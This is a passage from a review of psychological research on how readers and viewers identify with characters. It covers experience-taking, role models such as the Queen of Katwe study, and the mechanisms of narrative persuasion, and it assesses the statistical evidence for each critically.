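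Kaufman and Libby distinguish experience-taking from perspective-taking, the deliberate effort to work out what someone else thinks or feels. Earlier research suggested that people take another's perspective by starting from how they would react and then adjusting, which makes their self-concept more active. Experience-taking should require a less active self-concept. Kaufman and Libby also mention unpublished data in which telling readers to take a character's perspective reduced experience-taking.

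The experience-taking scale has seven statements, which readers rated from 1 to 9. The statements follow Cohen's advice on measuring identification, and most, such as "I could empathize with the situation of the character in the story," would fit an ordinary identification questionnaire. One is about understanding events as though the reader were the character, but none is about readers forgetting themselves. A high score therefore can't show that the character's identity replaced the reader's. The evidence for that has to come from experiments that change readers' self-awareness.

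### Making readers more or less self-aware

In the first study, 38 students completed a questionnaire about how much they reflect on themselves. A week later they read a first-person story about a new student at a party, who dreads singing karaoke, looks for a quiet spot and slips away early. The more self-reflective students reported less experience-taking (r = −0.37) and rated themselves as less introverted after reading (r = −0.41). Self-reflective people are usually more introverted, so existing personality differences alone are unlikely to explain the second result.

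The second study tested cause and effect with 53 students and the same story. Half first read that the researchers had no interest in them as individuals, that each represented "an average student", and that a code number would replace their personal details. These students reported more experience-taking than the others (5.76 against 5.01, d ≈ 0.7) and rated themselves as more introverted (5.87 against 4.91, d ≈ 0.8). But the instruction also encouraged them to think of themselves as typical students just before they read about a student, so it may instead have worked by making them more aware of a group they shared with the character.

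In the third study, 123 students read in a cubicle with a large mirror, which either faced them or faced the wall. Seeing one's reflection tends to increase self-awareness, and it reduced experience-taking from 6.47 to 5.52 (d ≈ 0.6). It did not affect how well students remembered the story, so the mirror probably wasn't just a distraction. The students read about the introvert at the party, an extrovert at the same party, or a student who helps to clean up the campus. The table shows how introverted they rated themselves afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 9:

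| Story | Mirror facing the wall | Mirror facing the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Introvert at a party | 4.70 | 3.44 |
| Extrovert at a party | 2.93 | 3.66 |
| Student cleaning up the campus | 3.03 | 2.77 |

Kaufman and Libby concluded that self-awareness made readers less likely to take on either character's personality. The results for the introvert fit this conclusion well. When readers could not see themselves in a mirror, those who read the introvert's story rated themselves as much more introverted than those who read the campus story. The gap was smaller when readers could see themselves.

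The results for the extrovert fit less well. When there was no mirror, readers of that story rated themselves as hardly any more extroverted than readers of the campus story (2.93 against 3.03), so there is little sign that they took on the character's personality. The difference between the stories came mainly from readers who could see themselves in a mirror. Among them, those who read about the extrovert rated themselves as more introverted than those who read the campus story (3.66 against 2.77). They seem to have moved away from the character, perhaps because the mirror led them to compare themselves with someone who was enjoying the party more than they would have. Psychologists call a shift towards another person assimilation and a shift away from them contrast. Experience-taking explains assimilation but not contrast, because a reader who merely failed to become the character should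 stay the same.

### A story about voting

The fourth study varied both the narrator's voice and the character's group. A week before Ohio's presidential primary in March 2008, 82 students at Ohio State University read about a student called Paul, who votes despite car trouble, rain and long queues. Paul attended either Ohio State or Denison, another university in Ohio, and the story was in either the first or the third person. After the election, an online questionnaire asked the students whether they had voted. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

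| Voice | Paul's university | Students who said they voted |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Ohio State | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| First person | Denison | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Third person | Ohio State | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Third person | Denison | 9 of 21 (43%) |

Experience-taking was also highest in the first group, at 6.86 against an average of 6.11 in the other three. Sharing a university with Paul made no detectable difference by itself. In the third-person versions, students were less likely to report voting if Paul attended their own university. If the results are right, a shared label helps only when the story is also written to encourage readers to take the character's place.

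But the voting result is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two first-person groups runs from about 8 to 65 percentage points. If just one of the 13 voters in the first group had reported not voting, the difference among the four groups would not have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). The researchers relied on students' own reports and did not check official records. The groups also did not differ significantly in how likely they said they were to vote when asked straight after reading. Kaufman and Libby suggest this was because nearly everyone said they would vote, which left little room for a difference.

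A gap of 36 points is also far larger than other research on turnout would suggest. According to *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026), efforts to increase turnout usually add zero to four points. Those figures compare people who were encouraged to vote with people who were not, whereas all of Kaufman and Libby's students read about someone voting. Changing the narrator or university should therefore have an even smaller effect.

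Gelman and colleagues describe a similar case. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that asking people about being "a voter", rather than about voting, raised turnout by 11 percentage points in one experiment and 14 in another. The experiments involved 88 and 214 people and measured turnout with official records. Three large field experiments by another group then found approximately no effect. Bryan and colleagues objected that the elections in the first two were not competitive enough, but the third covered closer races and found the same result.

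The true effect of Paul's story, if there is one, is therefore probably much smaller than 36 points. Reliably detecting a four-point difference would take about 2,350 people per group, rather than 20.

### Revealing the character's group early or late

Kaufman and Libby's last two studies tested whether revealing a character's out-group membership late in a story would keep it from hindering experience-taking. In the fifth study, 78 heterosexual male students read a first-person account of a student's day. In one version, the narrator's boyfriend phones in the first paragraph, and in another he phones about two-thirds of the way through. In a third, a girlfriend phones at that later point. The researchers left out eight students who misremembered the narrator's sexual orientation.

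The sixth study used the same design with 139 white students, ten of whom the researchers left out for misidentifying the narrator's race. The narrator's name, Jamal, suggested that he was black, either in the first paragraph or about halfway through. In the third version his name was Jeremy, which also appeared halfway through. These were the average scores:

| Measure | Out-group, revealed early | Out-group, revealed late | In-group, revealed late |
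|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual orientation** | | | |
| Experience-taking (1–9) | 5.57 | 6.41 | 6.68 |
| Favourable attitude to gay people (1–5) | 3.29 | 4.25 | 3.55 |
| **Race** | | | |
| Experience-taking (1–9) | 5.07 | 6.09 | 5.71 |
| Racism score (1–9) | 4.25 | 3.19 | 3.41 |

In both studies, readers who learned the out-group label late reported significantly more experience-taking than those who learned it early (d ≈ 0.7), and about as much as readers of the in-group story. An out-group label therefore seems to block experience-taking when readers know it from the start, but to have much less effect when they learn it after taking the character's place.

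However, most readers of the late versions probably assumed that the narrator was like them until they read otherwise, rather than leaving his group undecided. They answered the questionnaire about the whole story at the end, so their scores may largely reflect the part they read before the reveal. Some may have stopped taking on the character's experience as soon as the boyfriend phoned. Separate questions about the pages before and after the call could help to settle this. Reluctance to admit feeling like a gay man is a less likely explanation for the difference, because readers of both versions knew the narrator was gay by the time they answered.

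The late reveal also affected attitudes differently in the two studies. Readers who found out late that the narrator was gay had more favourable attitudes than readers of the story about a straight man, so the late reveal seems to have improved their attitudes. Readers who found out late that the narrator was black were no less prejudiced than readers of the story about a white man. In that study, the early reveal made readers more prejudiced.

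This may be because an early label gives readers a stereotype with which to interpret what follows. After the reveal, Jamal does several things that could seem hostile, such as demanding his money back from a shop and pretending to have diabetes to avoid giving blood. Readers who knew his race from the start rated him as more hostile than those who learned it halfway through (3.25 against 2.45). Kaufman and Libby think that experience-taking reduced the stereotyping, but stereotyping could also have reduced experience-taking, since a reader who is already judging Jamal may find it harder to imagine being him.

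Some of these effects are again surprisingly large. Changing where one phone call appeared in the story changed readers' attitudes to gay people by about 1.6 standard deviations. For comparison, Gelman and colleagues report that long, carefully planned conversations with voters usually change opinions by less than a tenth of a standard deviation after a few days. Kaufman and Libby measured attitudes straight after the story, when the effect would be strongest, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

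### Other evidence that stories change the self-concept

Other researchers, who do not rely on the idea that the reader's identity recedes, have also found that people describe themselves as more like a character after a story. In *You are who you watch*, Sestir and Green (2010) showed 118 people film clips under conditions designed to produce high or low identification, then asked them which traits applied to them. According to OnFiction (2011), a blog about the psychology of fiction, traits that the viewer and the character already shared came to mind more readily after high identification. There was only some evidence that viewers also claimed traits they had not previously seen in themselves. A film may therefore mainly remind people of traits they already knew they had. A story about a shy student could do the same, because most people can remember feeling awkward at a party.

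Readers can also take on the identity of a character's group. In Gabriel and Young's experiment with passages about wizards and vampires, described earlier, readers associated themselves more closely with whichever group they had read about, both on direct questions and on the reaction-time test. Gabriel and Young linked this to the human need for connection. Because both groups are fictional, this kind of assimilation can't require readers to share a group's label beforehand. But identifying with wizards or vampires doesn't conflict with any group that readers already belong to, so it may be easier than taking the place of a character whose group they see as opposed to their own.

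A story may affect how well people perform. *Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2011 experiment by Markus Appel in which people who had read about a stupid football hooligan did worse on a knowledge test than people who had read a different story. This resembles a 1998 experiment in which thinking about professors improved people's general knowledge scores. Psychologists call such effects behavioural priming. Kaufman and Libby regarded them as fairly robust, but confidence in them has since fallen. Gelman and colleagues note that Daniel Kahneman told readers of his 2011 bestseller that they had no choice but to accept such findings, and later changed his mind. Appel's result therefore needs to be replicated.

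Whether readers assimilate to a character may depend on how they approach the story. In *Stories can influence the self concept* (Richter, Appel and Calio, 2014), women read about a character in a traditional female role. The story made them rate themselves as more feminine if they became absorbed in it and were not inclined to compare themselves with others. This fits the mirror study, where readers who could see themselves may have been making such a comparison.

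Isberner and colleagues tested whether fictional heroines could change people's general self-efficacy, their belief that they can cope with difficulties. In their first experiment, 77 people read or watched scenes from three Disney stories in which the heroines either stood up for themselves, as in *Pocahontas*, or were passive, as in *Cinderella*. The heroines' behaviour affected self-efficacy only in people who were strongly transported into the stories, meaning absorbed in them. Transportation was not randomly assigned, so these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers therefore manipulated transportation and identification in a second experiment, and found that both helped to explain the effect on self-efficacy. Experience-taking could account for the heroines' influence, but Bandura's simpler explanation, that people gain confidence from watching others succeed,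 fits the results equally well.

Doyle and Hodges (2025) conclude from a broad review that identification changes people's self-concept when something about the character is relevant to them. They also think that similarity makes identification more likely, though its average effect in experiments is small. Their conclusion about relevance is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers have to lose sight of themselves, because readers can't easily notice that a character is relevant to them without thinking about themselves.

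Both could be right if they apply at different moments. Tukachinsky Forster argues that audiences follow a story both as themselves and as the character, and that the balance keeps shifting. Ruth might forget herself during Olga's climb, then put the book down and wonder whether she is braver than she thought.

### The lack of replications

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of Kaufman and Libby's six studies. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replication attempts. Its list for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published the studies, has no entry for them. The list records attempts to replicate five other articles from 2012, of which two succeeded and three failed. Researchers may prefer to replicate findings they already doubt, so we can't infer from these figures how likely Kaufman and Libby's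 results are to replicate.

The statistics in the original article are another reason for caution. In every study, Kaufman and Libby tested whether experience-taking mediated, or accounted for, the effect on readers' traits, attitudes or behaviour. The test's z value must exceed 1.96 to be significant. The first test in each study gave 1.97, 2.08, 1.98, 2.06, 1.99 and 2.03. If the true values were close to these, each test had only slightly better than an even chance of reaching significance, and all six would be significant only about 2 or 3% of the time.

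This pattern could be due to luck, but unpublished failures or flexible analysis would also produce it. Gelman and colleagues point out that researchers can get significant results without intending to mislead, because they make many reasonable choices about which data to include and how to analyse them. The experiments that randomly assigned participants to see the mirror or the early label are better evidence than the mediation tests, but they also used small samples.

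The closest to an independent test is a pair of experiments by Igartua and Guerrero-Martín on migrants' stories, which gave conflicting results on whether similarity matters more when the story is told in the first person. Neither experiment tested whether people take on a character's traits or copy what the character does.

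## Wishful identification and role models

Kaufman and Libby thought readers had to lose sight of themselves to take on a character's identity. Wanting to be like a character, or wishful identification, is different because people can hardly want to be braver without some idea of how brave they already are. In 1975 the Swedish researchers von Feilitzen and Linné distinguished it from similarity identification, in which viewers identify with a character because of important characteristics they share. Most researchers now separate similarity from identification, but wishful identification has survived as a concept almost unchanged.

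*Exploring Similarity Characteristics* (2017), which is about people's favourite celebrities, reports that researchers have sometimes used "identification" and "wishful identification" interchangeably. If a study reports that boys identified with a soldier in a film, they may have felt his fear under fire, or they may have wanted to be like him without sharing that fear.

### What people admire in characters

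In 1996 Cynthia Hoffner interviewed 155 children aged seven to twelve about their favourite television characters. Nearly all the boys chose a male character, but only about half of the girls chose a female one. Both boys and girls wanted more strongly to be like male favourites they considered intelligent. Girls also wanted more strongly to be like male favourites they found funny. When girls had a female favourite, her attractiveness was the only trait that predicted wishful identification. This may reflect the female characters on television at the time as much as the girls' own preferences.

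Hoffner and Martha Buchanan asked 208 young adults similar questions in 2005. Each person rated a favourite male and a favourite female character, and said how much they wanted to be like them. These attributes predicted wishful identification:

| Viewers | Characters of their own sex | Characters of the other sex |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Successful, intelligent, violent | Successful, admired |
| Women | Successful, intelligent, attractive, admired | Successful, admired |

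Success appears in every cell. The men's list also includes violence, which suggests that viewers can want to be like a character they don't consider good.

Both men and women also had a stronger wish to be like characters of their own sex and characters whose attitudes seemed similar to theirs. People usually want to be like someone who has something they lack, but a viewer can share a character's attitudes without sharing the character's achievements. Ruth may agree with Olga that most people are too cautious, for example, without ever having climbed a mountain. Wishful identification may be strongest when a character has the viewer's values and a much better record of acting on them.

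Like the surveys on similarity and identification, these can't show which came first. Asking only about favourite characters also leaves out successful ones whom viewers dislike.

A later survey also leaves cause and effect unclear. In *Identification With Characters in Parasocial Relationships Predicts Sharing Their Personality Traits*, Rarity, Leitao and Rutchick questioned 829 fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony*, mostly men, with an average age of 24. Each of the six main ponies represents a virtue. Fans who felt closer to the kind pony described themselves as kinder (r = 0.33), and the correlation for the funny pony and humour was similar (r = 0.34). The researchers point out that fans may prefer characters who already resemble them, or may change to match the characters they like. They measured closeness with overlapping circles rather than asking whom the fans wanted to be like. Still,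 the correlations are evidence against the idea that people mainly feel close to characters with virtues they lack, unless fans who once lacked those virtues had since developed them.

### Adults who control rewards

Successful people might attract imitators because of what they have or because of what they can do for others. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1963) tested these possibilities with nursery-school children, in an experiment separate from their filmed-aggression study published the same year.

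They compared three theories. John Whiting's status envy theory was that children identify with an adult because they envy the food, attention and affection that adult gets. According to the social power theory, children copy whoever controls the rewards. Hobart Mowrer's secondary reinforcement theory was that children copy an adult who has rewarded them, because they come to associate that adult's behaviour with pleasant things.

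Each child spent time with a man and a woman, one of whom controlled a collection of attractive toys and treats. In one condition, this adult gave them to the other adult and ignored the child. In another, this adult gave them to the child and nothing to the other adult. The man controlled the collection for half of the children and the woman for the other half. Both adults then behaved in distinctive ways, and the researchers recorded which adult's behaviour the child copied.

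In both conditions, the children copied the adult in control more than the other adult. This counts against the status envy theory, because a child who watched someone else enjoy all the treats should have copied that person. It also counts against the idea that children copy only adults who have rewarded them, since in the first condition the adult in control had given them nothing.

Power could also lead children to copy the other sex. In 1963 this happened mainly among girls, but in Bussey and Bandura's 1984 experiments it happened among boys but not girls. The researchers had an explanation for each result, which makes both explanations less convincing. Some children in the 1963 experiment also assumed that the man owned everything in the room even when the woman was handing it out, so for them the experimenters had not really put her in charge.

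The experiment suggests one reason why a powerful or competent person might be worth copying despite being different from the observer. In Bandura's account, observers consider both whether a behaviour is rewarded and whether they would be rewarded for it too. A powerful person is good evidence of what is rewarded, although someone similar to the observer is good evidence of whether the observer would get the same result. A child who wants the toys may therefore reasonably start by copying the adult who has them. The experiment does not show that status always outweighs similarity, because both adults were much older than the children and sex was the only obvious similarity that varied.

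### Violent heroes in video games

The surveys measured what people wanted, which may differ from what they later did. Konijn, Nije Bijvank and Bushman looked for an effect on behaviour in *I wish I were a warrior* (2007). They randomly assigned 112 Dutch teenage boys, all in less academic schooling, to play a violent or a non-violent video game. Half the games of each kind were realistic and half were fantasy. The boys also said how much they wished they were like the character in the game.

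Each boy then played a reaction-time contest against another boy, who did not exist. The winner of each round could choose how loud a noise to blast through the loser's headphones. The researchers told the boys that the loudest settings could permanently damage their opponent's hearing. Boys who had played a violent game and wished they were like its violent character chose the loudest noise. Some of them chose levels they believed to be harmful, although the opponent had done nothing to provoke them. Boys were more likely to wish they were like the character if the game was realistic or if they felt immersed in it.

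The researchers concluded that identifying with violent characters makes players more aggressive, but the experiment can't establish this. They randomly assigned the games, but couldn't assign how much a boy wanted to be the warrior. They adjusted for how aggressive the boys usually were, how much they sought excitement and how often they played games. Even so, a boy who felt like hurting someone that afternoon might have both admired the warrior and turned up the volume. Only about 28 boys played each of the four kinds of game, so few boys both played a violent game and strongly wished to be its hero.

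The boys also had not seen a character use the noise. If the result is real, they became more aggressive in general rather than copying a particular act.

The evidence about violent games in general has weakened since then. In 2017 Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed a large meta-analysis and found signs that missing unpublished studies had inflated the average effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments. In a 2019 study of about 1,000 British teenagers, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein fixed their analysis in advance and found that teenagers who played more violent games were no more aggressive, according to their parents or carers. Critics have also complained that researchers score the noise contest in many different ways, which makes it easier to find a significant result by chance.

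None of this directly tests Konijn and colleagues' claim about players who want to be like a violent hero. An effect limited to those players could be hard to detect in an average over all players. But if violent games have little effect in general, a large effect in one subgroup of a small experiment needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### *Queen of Katwe* and exam results

There is better evidence that an admirable character can change what people do. *Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,500 secondary-school students in Kampala, Uganda, who went to the cinema shortly before their national exams in 2016. About half saw *Queen of Katwe*, a Disney film based on the life of Phiona Mutesi. Phiona grows up in a Kampala slum, where she sells corn. She joins a chess club for the free food and discovers that she is good at the game. To play in tournaments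 she has to get into a school with a chess programme, so she learns to read and write, and she eventually becomes a champion.

The other students saw *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, a fantasy adventure with no Ugandan characters. Most of the students had rarely or never been to a cinema, so Riley used this comparison film to be sure that any benefit came from the main film rather than the outing. An assistant at the door randomly assigned each student to a film by drawing a ticket from a bag.

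The younger students, who were 17 on average, began their exams about a week later. The table shows how many failed maths:

| Students | Failed maths after the fantasy film | Estimated change after *Queen of Katwe* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | −11 points |
| Girls | 32% | −14 points |
| Boys | 22% | −8 points |
| Lower half in an earlier mock exam | 54% | −28 points |
| Upper half in an earlier mock exam | 3% | +5 points (not significant) |

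The overall fall in failures is statistically significant even after allowing for the number of subjects Riley examined, but its size is less certain. When Riley used a method that took every grade into account, the estimated fall was only about 5 points. The film had no detectable effect on English or on total scores, and the difference between girls and boys could be due to chance.

A student can't learn much maths in a week, but Riley suggests that a little extra effort was enough for those just below the pass mark to pass. This would explain why the weaker students benefited and the stronger ones did not.

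The older students, who were 19 on average, had about a month before their exams. Their overall scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations. In the compulsory maths or computing exam paper, the girls who were not specialising in science improved by 0.34 standard deviations, while boys' scores did not detectably change. The difference between girls and boys was statistically significant, unlike in the younger students' maths exam.

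Some effects seem to have lasted. Among the younger girls who saw the fantasy film, 21% took the final school exam two years later, compared with 32% of the boys. Seeing *Queen of Katwe* raised the girls' rate by about 12 points, enough to close the gap. The journal version of the study, Riley (2024), also reports that the effects on exams were largest for girls and that girls who saw *Queen of Katwe* were more likely to stay in education. This is an impressive result for a trip that cost about $5 per student, and other researchers should try to repeat it.

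It is harder to tell why the film worked. Riley had exam and school records but no questionnaires, so nobody knows whether the students wanted to be like Phiona, felt her emotions during the film, or did neither. The film may have raised their ambitions or convinced them that education is worthwhile. For girls, it may also have weakened the stereotype that women are bad at maths, since people associate chess with men. The film also contains a lot of direct advice. Phiona's coach tells his pupils that everyone loses and that they should reset the pieces and play again. That advice is useful a week before an exam, regardless of who gives it.

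Riley also checked whether students who were more like Phiona benefited more. In the younger class, coming from Kampala or being raised by a single mother, as Phiona was, made no difference. In the older class, students raised by a single mother gained more in the compulsory maths or computing paper, but students from Kampala did not.

This is only weak evidence that similarity is unimportant, because even the students least like Phiona were Ugandans of roughly her age. A better test would compare role models from different backgrounds, as in a 2008 experiment by Trang Nguyen in Madagascar that Riley describes. Hearing from a role model greatly improved test scores, but only if the role model had grown up poor, as many of the students had. Poor students can learn little about their own prospects from a successful person who grew up rich, even if that person is just as impressive.

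### When a role model discourages people

Other people's success can also be depressing. Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda investigated when this happens in a 1997 article on "superstars". In one experiment, students who planned to become teachers or accountants read about an outstanding teacher or accountant. Reading about the star affected how students rated themselves only if the star was in their own future profession.

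In another experiment, accounting students read about a brilliant student in the final year of their course. First-year students, who still had time to do as well, rated themselves more highly afterwards, and many wrote that this student had inspired them. Final-year students, who had missed their chance, did not benefit, and if anything thought slightly less of themselves. Lockwood and Kunda found a similar difference between students who believed that ability can improve and those who thought it was fixed. There is therefore better evidence that unattainable success fails to inspire people than that it harms them.

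The final-year students were more like the star than the first-years were, because they were in the same year of the same course as the star, and this similarity made the comparison worse for them. Olga might inspire Ruth partly because Ruth has 20 years to catch up, while a climber of Olga's age who has never managed a difficult route might prefer not to watch her.

Phiona's progress from selling corn to attending a good school was probably more relevant to the weaker students in Kampala than her chess trophies were. Becoming a chess champion looks unattainable because few people do it, but the students only had to pass exams, and Phiona begins with less education than any of them.

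Much of the research on role models concerns science and mathematics, where schools and universities hope that successful women and members of ethnic minorities will encourage students from the same groups. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lawner and colleagues found that such role models had a small positive effect on average. In 2021 Jessica Gladstone and Andrei Cimpian reviewed 55 articles and called the evidence mixed. They recommended role models who are competent, who resemble students in meaningful ways and whose success seems attainable. They also recommended giving priority to role models from underrepresented groups, partly because these seemed to motivate students from other groups too. If so, belonging to the same group can't fully explain why role models motivate students.

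Sharing a group may also fail to help if students see the role model as an exception. A girl who thinks that girls are bad at physics can decide that a brilliant woman physicist is unusual. In 2012 Diana Betz and Denise Sekaquaptewa found that girls aged about 11 to 13 were less interested in maths after reading about successful women in science who were conspicuously feminine than after reading about ones who were not. Girls who disliked science and maths thought that being both feminine and successful in science was especially hard to achieve. Presumably, a school might add the same kind of feminine details to make scientists seem more like the girls.

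Showing how someone succeeded may make them seem less exceptional. In the fractions experiment by Schunk and colleagues, children learned more from a child who struggled and improved than from one who made no mistakes. *Queen of Katwe* shows Phiona losing games and learning to read years later than other children. A film that began with her winning a tournament might only have persuaded the students that she was a genius.

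## Identification as the route from a story to attitudes and behaviour

Riley found that *Queen of Katwe* improved exam results, but could not tell whether identification contributed. Researchers who study narrative persuasion, the influence of stories on what people believe and do, usually start with a theory of why stories persuade, and identification is central to several of these theories. On the usual account, some feature of a story makes people identify with a character. This makes them less inclined to argue, or lets them see an issue from the character's side, and their attitudes move towards the character's.

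### Why a story might persuade

Psychologists first developed theories of persuasion for speeches and advertisements. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986, people weigh the arguments if they care about an issue and can think about it. Otherwise, they use shortcuts such as whether the speaker seems trustworthy. People who notice that someone is trying to persuade them tend to resist, often by thinking of counter-arguments.

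In 2002 Michael Slater and Donna Rouner extended this model to stories. As Hoeken (2017) explains in *Narrative impact*, they expected an absorbed audience to argue less, because a story's persuasive aim is less obvious and arguing would spoil their enjoyment. They also expected people to adopt the opinions of characters they identify with. Suppose Olga, the climber in Ruth's film, thinks parents should let children take more risks. Ruth's mother might have several objections if she heard Olga say this in an interview, but she may not think of any if she hears it in the film while sharing Olga's memories of a timid childhood.

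Other theories rely less on identification. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock's transportation-imagery model attributes persuasion to absorption in the story and the vivid images it produces. In Bandura's theory, people learn from what happens to the characters. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, mention a simpler possibility, that people will watch a drama even if they would avoid its message in any other form.

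The evidence that stories reduce resistance is modest. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) combined nine experiments and found that stories met with slightly less resistance than other messages (d = 0.21). In another 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less, but the correlation was only −0.13, so engagement accounted for less than 2% of the variation in resistance. Engagement includes transportation as well as identification, so this correlation is not specific to identification. *Narrative Voice Matters!*, an article about anti-smoking messages, calls the evidence that identification reduces resistance inconclusive.

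### One story from two sides

Researchers can test the role of identification by keeping the events of a story the same and changing who tells it. For *De rol van identificatie in narratieve overtuiging* ("The role of identification in narrative persuasion"), De Graaf, Sanders and colleagues (2007) wrote a story about a man in a wheelchair who applies for a job as a web designer at a struggling company. Half of the 60 readers got the applicant's account, and the other half got that of a young manager who worries about how clients will react. Neither version reveals whether the applicant gets the job.

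The readers then rated their empathy with each man, and how far they agreed that employers should favour disabled applicants over equally suitable ones. These were the average scores on scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Applicant's account | Manager's account |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with the applicant | 5.78 | 4.75 |
| Empathy with the manager | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Support for favouring disabled applicants | 3.99 | 3.49 |

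Readers felt more empathy for each man when he was the one telling the story, though both groups felt more for the applicant than for the other man. Those who read the applicant's account were also more in favour of helping disabled applicants (d ≈ 0.5), although this difference was significant only in a one-sided test. Empathy did not explain the difference in opinion, because among people who read the same version, those with more empathy for the applicant were not significantly more likely to support the policy.

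De Graaf and colleagues suggested that the applicant's account might have changed opinions directly, because it told readers more about life in a wheelchair. The applicant also never asks for special treatment and just thinks he is right for the job, so readers couldn't have adopted the policy from him.

*Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (De Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues, 2012) reports clearer results from two larger experiments by the same team. In the first, 120 people read a story about two characters with opposing goals, which according to Walsh and colleagues was again about an interview for a web designer. In the second, 200 people read a different story, whose two characters held opposing opinions. In both experiments, the story's point of view affected identification and attitudes. This time identification mediated the effect on attitudes, though in the first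 experiment this was true of only one of the two characters.

The extra information in the applicant's account would still be a problem if each version gave readers different reasons to agree. Hoeken and Fikkers (2014) avoided this in *Issue-relevant thinking and identification as mechanisms of narrative persuasion* by giving 138 readers the same arguments. In their story, a student argues with a friend over whether to raise tuition fees. The student supports the increase in one version and opposes it in the other, and the friend takes the opposite side.

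The readers, who were students themselves, moved towards the main character's opinion. They identified with him more than with the friend even when he wanted higher fees, although this was against their own interests. About half thought about the arguments while reading, and Hoeken reports that those more involved in the story were no less likely to think about them. This counts against the idea that absorbed readers stop evaluating what they read. It fits better with the idea that readers see the issue from the main character's side, but they may also have taken his opinion to be the author's and deferred to it.

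### Multiplying two paths

Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator, as they did with perceived similarity in the film about the immigrant neighbour. When the mediator is identification, path *a* is how much a feature of the story changes identification. Path *b* is how much attitudes differ between people who saw the same version but identified more or less strongly. The indirect effect is the product of the two:

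indirect effect = *a* × *b*

For example, the best available estimate is that making a character similar to the audience raises identification by 0.14 standard deviations. Suppose that people who identify one standard deviation more strongly have attitudes 0.3 standard deviations closer to the character's. The effect of similarity on attitudes through identification is then:

0.14 × 0.3 = 0.042 standard deviations

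With an effect this small, the average person who sees a similar character ends up closer to the character's view than about 52% of the people who see a dissimilar one. Researchers would need almost 9,000 people in each group to detect this effect reliably by comparing the two groups' attitudes.

Point of view can have a much larger effect on identification. In the 2007 experiment, reading the applicant's own account raised empathy with him by about one standard deviation. If path *b* is again 0.3, the indirect effect on attitudes would be about 0.3 rather than 0.042. Campaigners would therefore probably change attitudes more by choosing whose point of view to tell the story from than by matching the hero's age to the audience's.

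### Why the second path may not be causal

Both calculations assume that the 0.3 is the effect of identification on attitudes. But people were randomly assigned only to a version of the story, not to a level of identification, so path *a* is causal and path *b* is only a correlation.

Suppose identification has no effect at all on attitudes to disabled applicants. Some readers might have a disabled brother, and they would probably identify more with the applicant and also be more in favour of helping people like him. If this kind of prior sympathy has a correlation of 0.5 with identification and 0.6 with attitudes after the story, identification and attitudes will still be correlated:

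0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

A researcher who didn't know about the brothers would again calculate an indirect effect of 0.042. With enough readers, this estimate would be statistically significant even though the true indirect effect is zero. Persuasion could also increase identification, because readers may feel closer to a character who has convinced them.

Prior attitudes affect identification. In *Story-Driven Insights*, Igartua, González-Vázquez and colleagues (2025) measured prejudice against immigrants in 927 people before showing them a short film. The more prejudiced viewers identified less with protagonists who spoke up for immigrants. Viewers who identified more felt warmer towards immigrants afterwards, but many of them had presumably felt warmer before the film.

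Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring attitudes before the story and adjusting for them, though there may be other common causes they haven't thought of. They can also run a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to produce the result by itself. If a weak one would be enough, the result is not convincing.

A better solution is to change the mediator itself. In their experiment on self-efficacy, Isberner and colleagues had people read a positive or negative review before the story. The review can affect how involved people get, while the story stays the same. However, it changes transportation and identification together, so it can't show which of them matters. A negative review might also make people trust the story less.

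Attempts to manipulate people's involvement in a story often fail, and even successful ones may not change how much the story persuades. In *The role of dimensions of narrative engagement in narrative persuasion*, de Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues gave some readers a task to do while reading and others a text with language errors. The task made readers feel less present in the story's world. But Isberner and colleagues list this team's work among the studies in which manipulating transportation did not have a matching effect on persuasion.

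A stronger design would randomly assign both the story's point of view and something that interferes with identification, such as the mirror in Kaufman and Libby's experiment. If point of view affected attitudes much less among people facing a mirror, this would be good evidence that identification was responsible for the effect. Researchers would also need to check that the mirror had not made people enjoy the story less.

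### Transportation and ease of understanding

Even if readers' involvement does affect their attitudes, the cause may be their absorption in the story, called transportation, rather than their involvement with a character. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies and found that transportation mediated the immediate persuasive effects of stories. This evidence has the same causal problem as the evidence for identification. Transportation and identification also tend to be so closely correlated that an analysis including both can't reliably separate their effects.

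Stories may also persuade because they are easy to follow, since people tend to have more confidence in information that takes little effort to process. *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (Bullock, Shulman and Huskey, 2021) tested this with 554 students, most of whom listened to a recording about the dangers of caffeine. Some heard a story about a person who takes an overdose, and others heard the same facts without a story.

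The students found the story slightly easier to follow, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Students who found a recording one point easier rated it 0.37 points more persuasive, which gives the story an indirect effect of 0.08 on persuasiveness. But overall, despite the article's title, students rated the factual recording as slightly more persuasive (5.60 against 5.38), and the two recordings did not differ detectably on the other outcomes.

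Surprisingly, students reported more identification after the factual recording, which had no character and referred only to students or workers in general. The questionnaire asked whether they felt similar to and connected with the character or group. A student can easily feel connected to other students without taking anyone's perspective, so this is a poor measure of identification in Cohen's sense.

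Bullock and colleagues also randomly added white noise to some of the recordings, which made them harder to follow. Comparing how well the noisy and clear recordings persuaded people is a better test of their theory than a correlation with students' own ratings of ease. The test would still be imperfect, because noise is also annoying.

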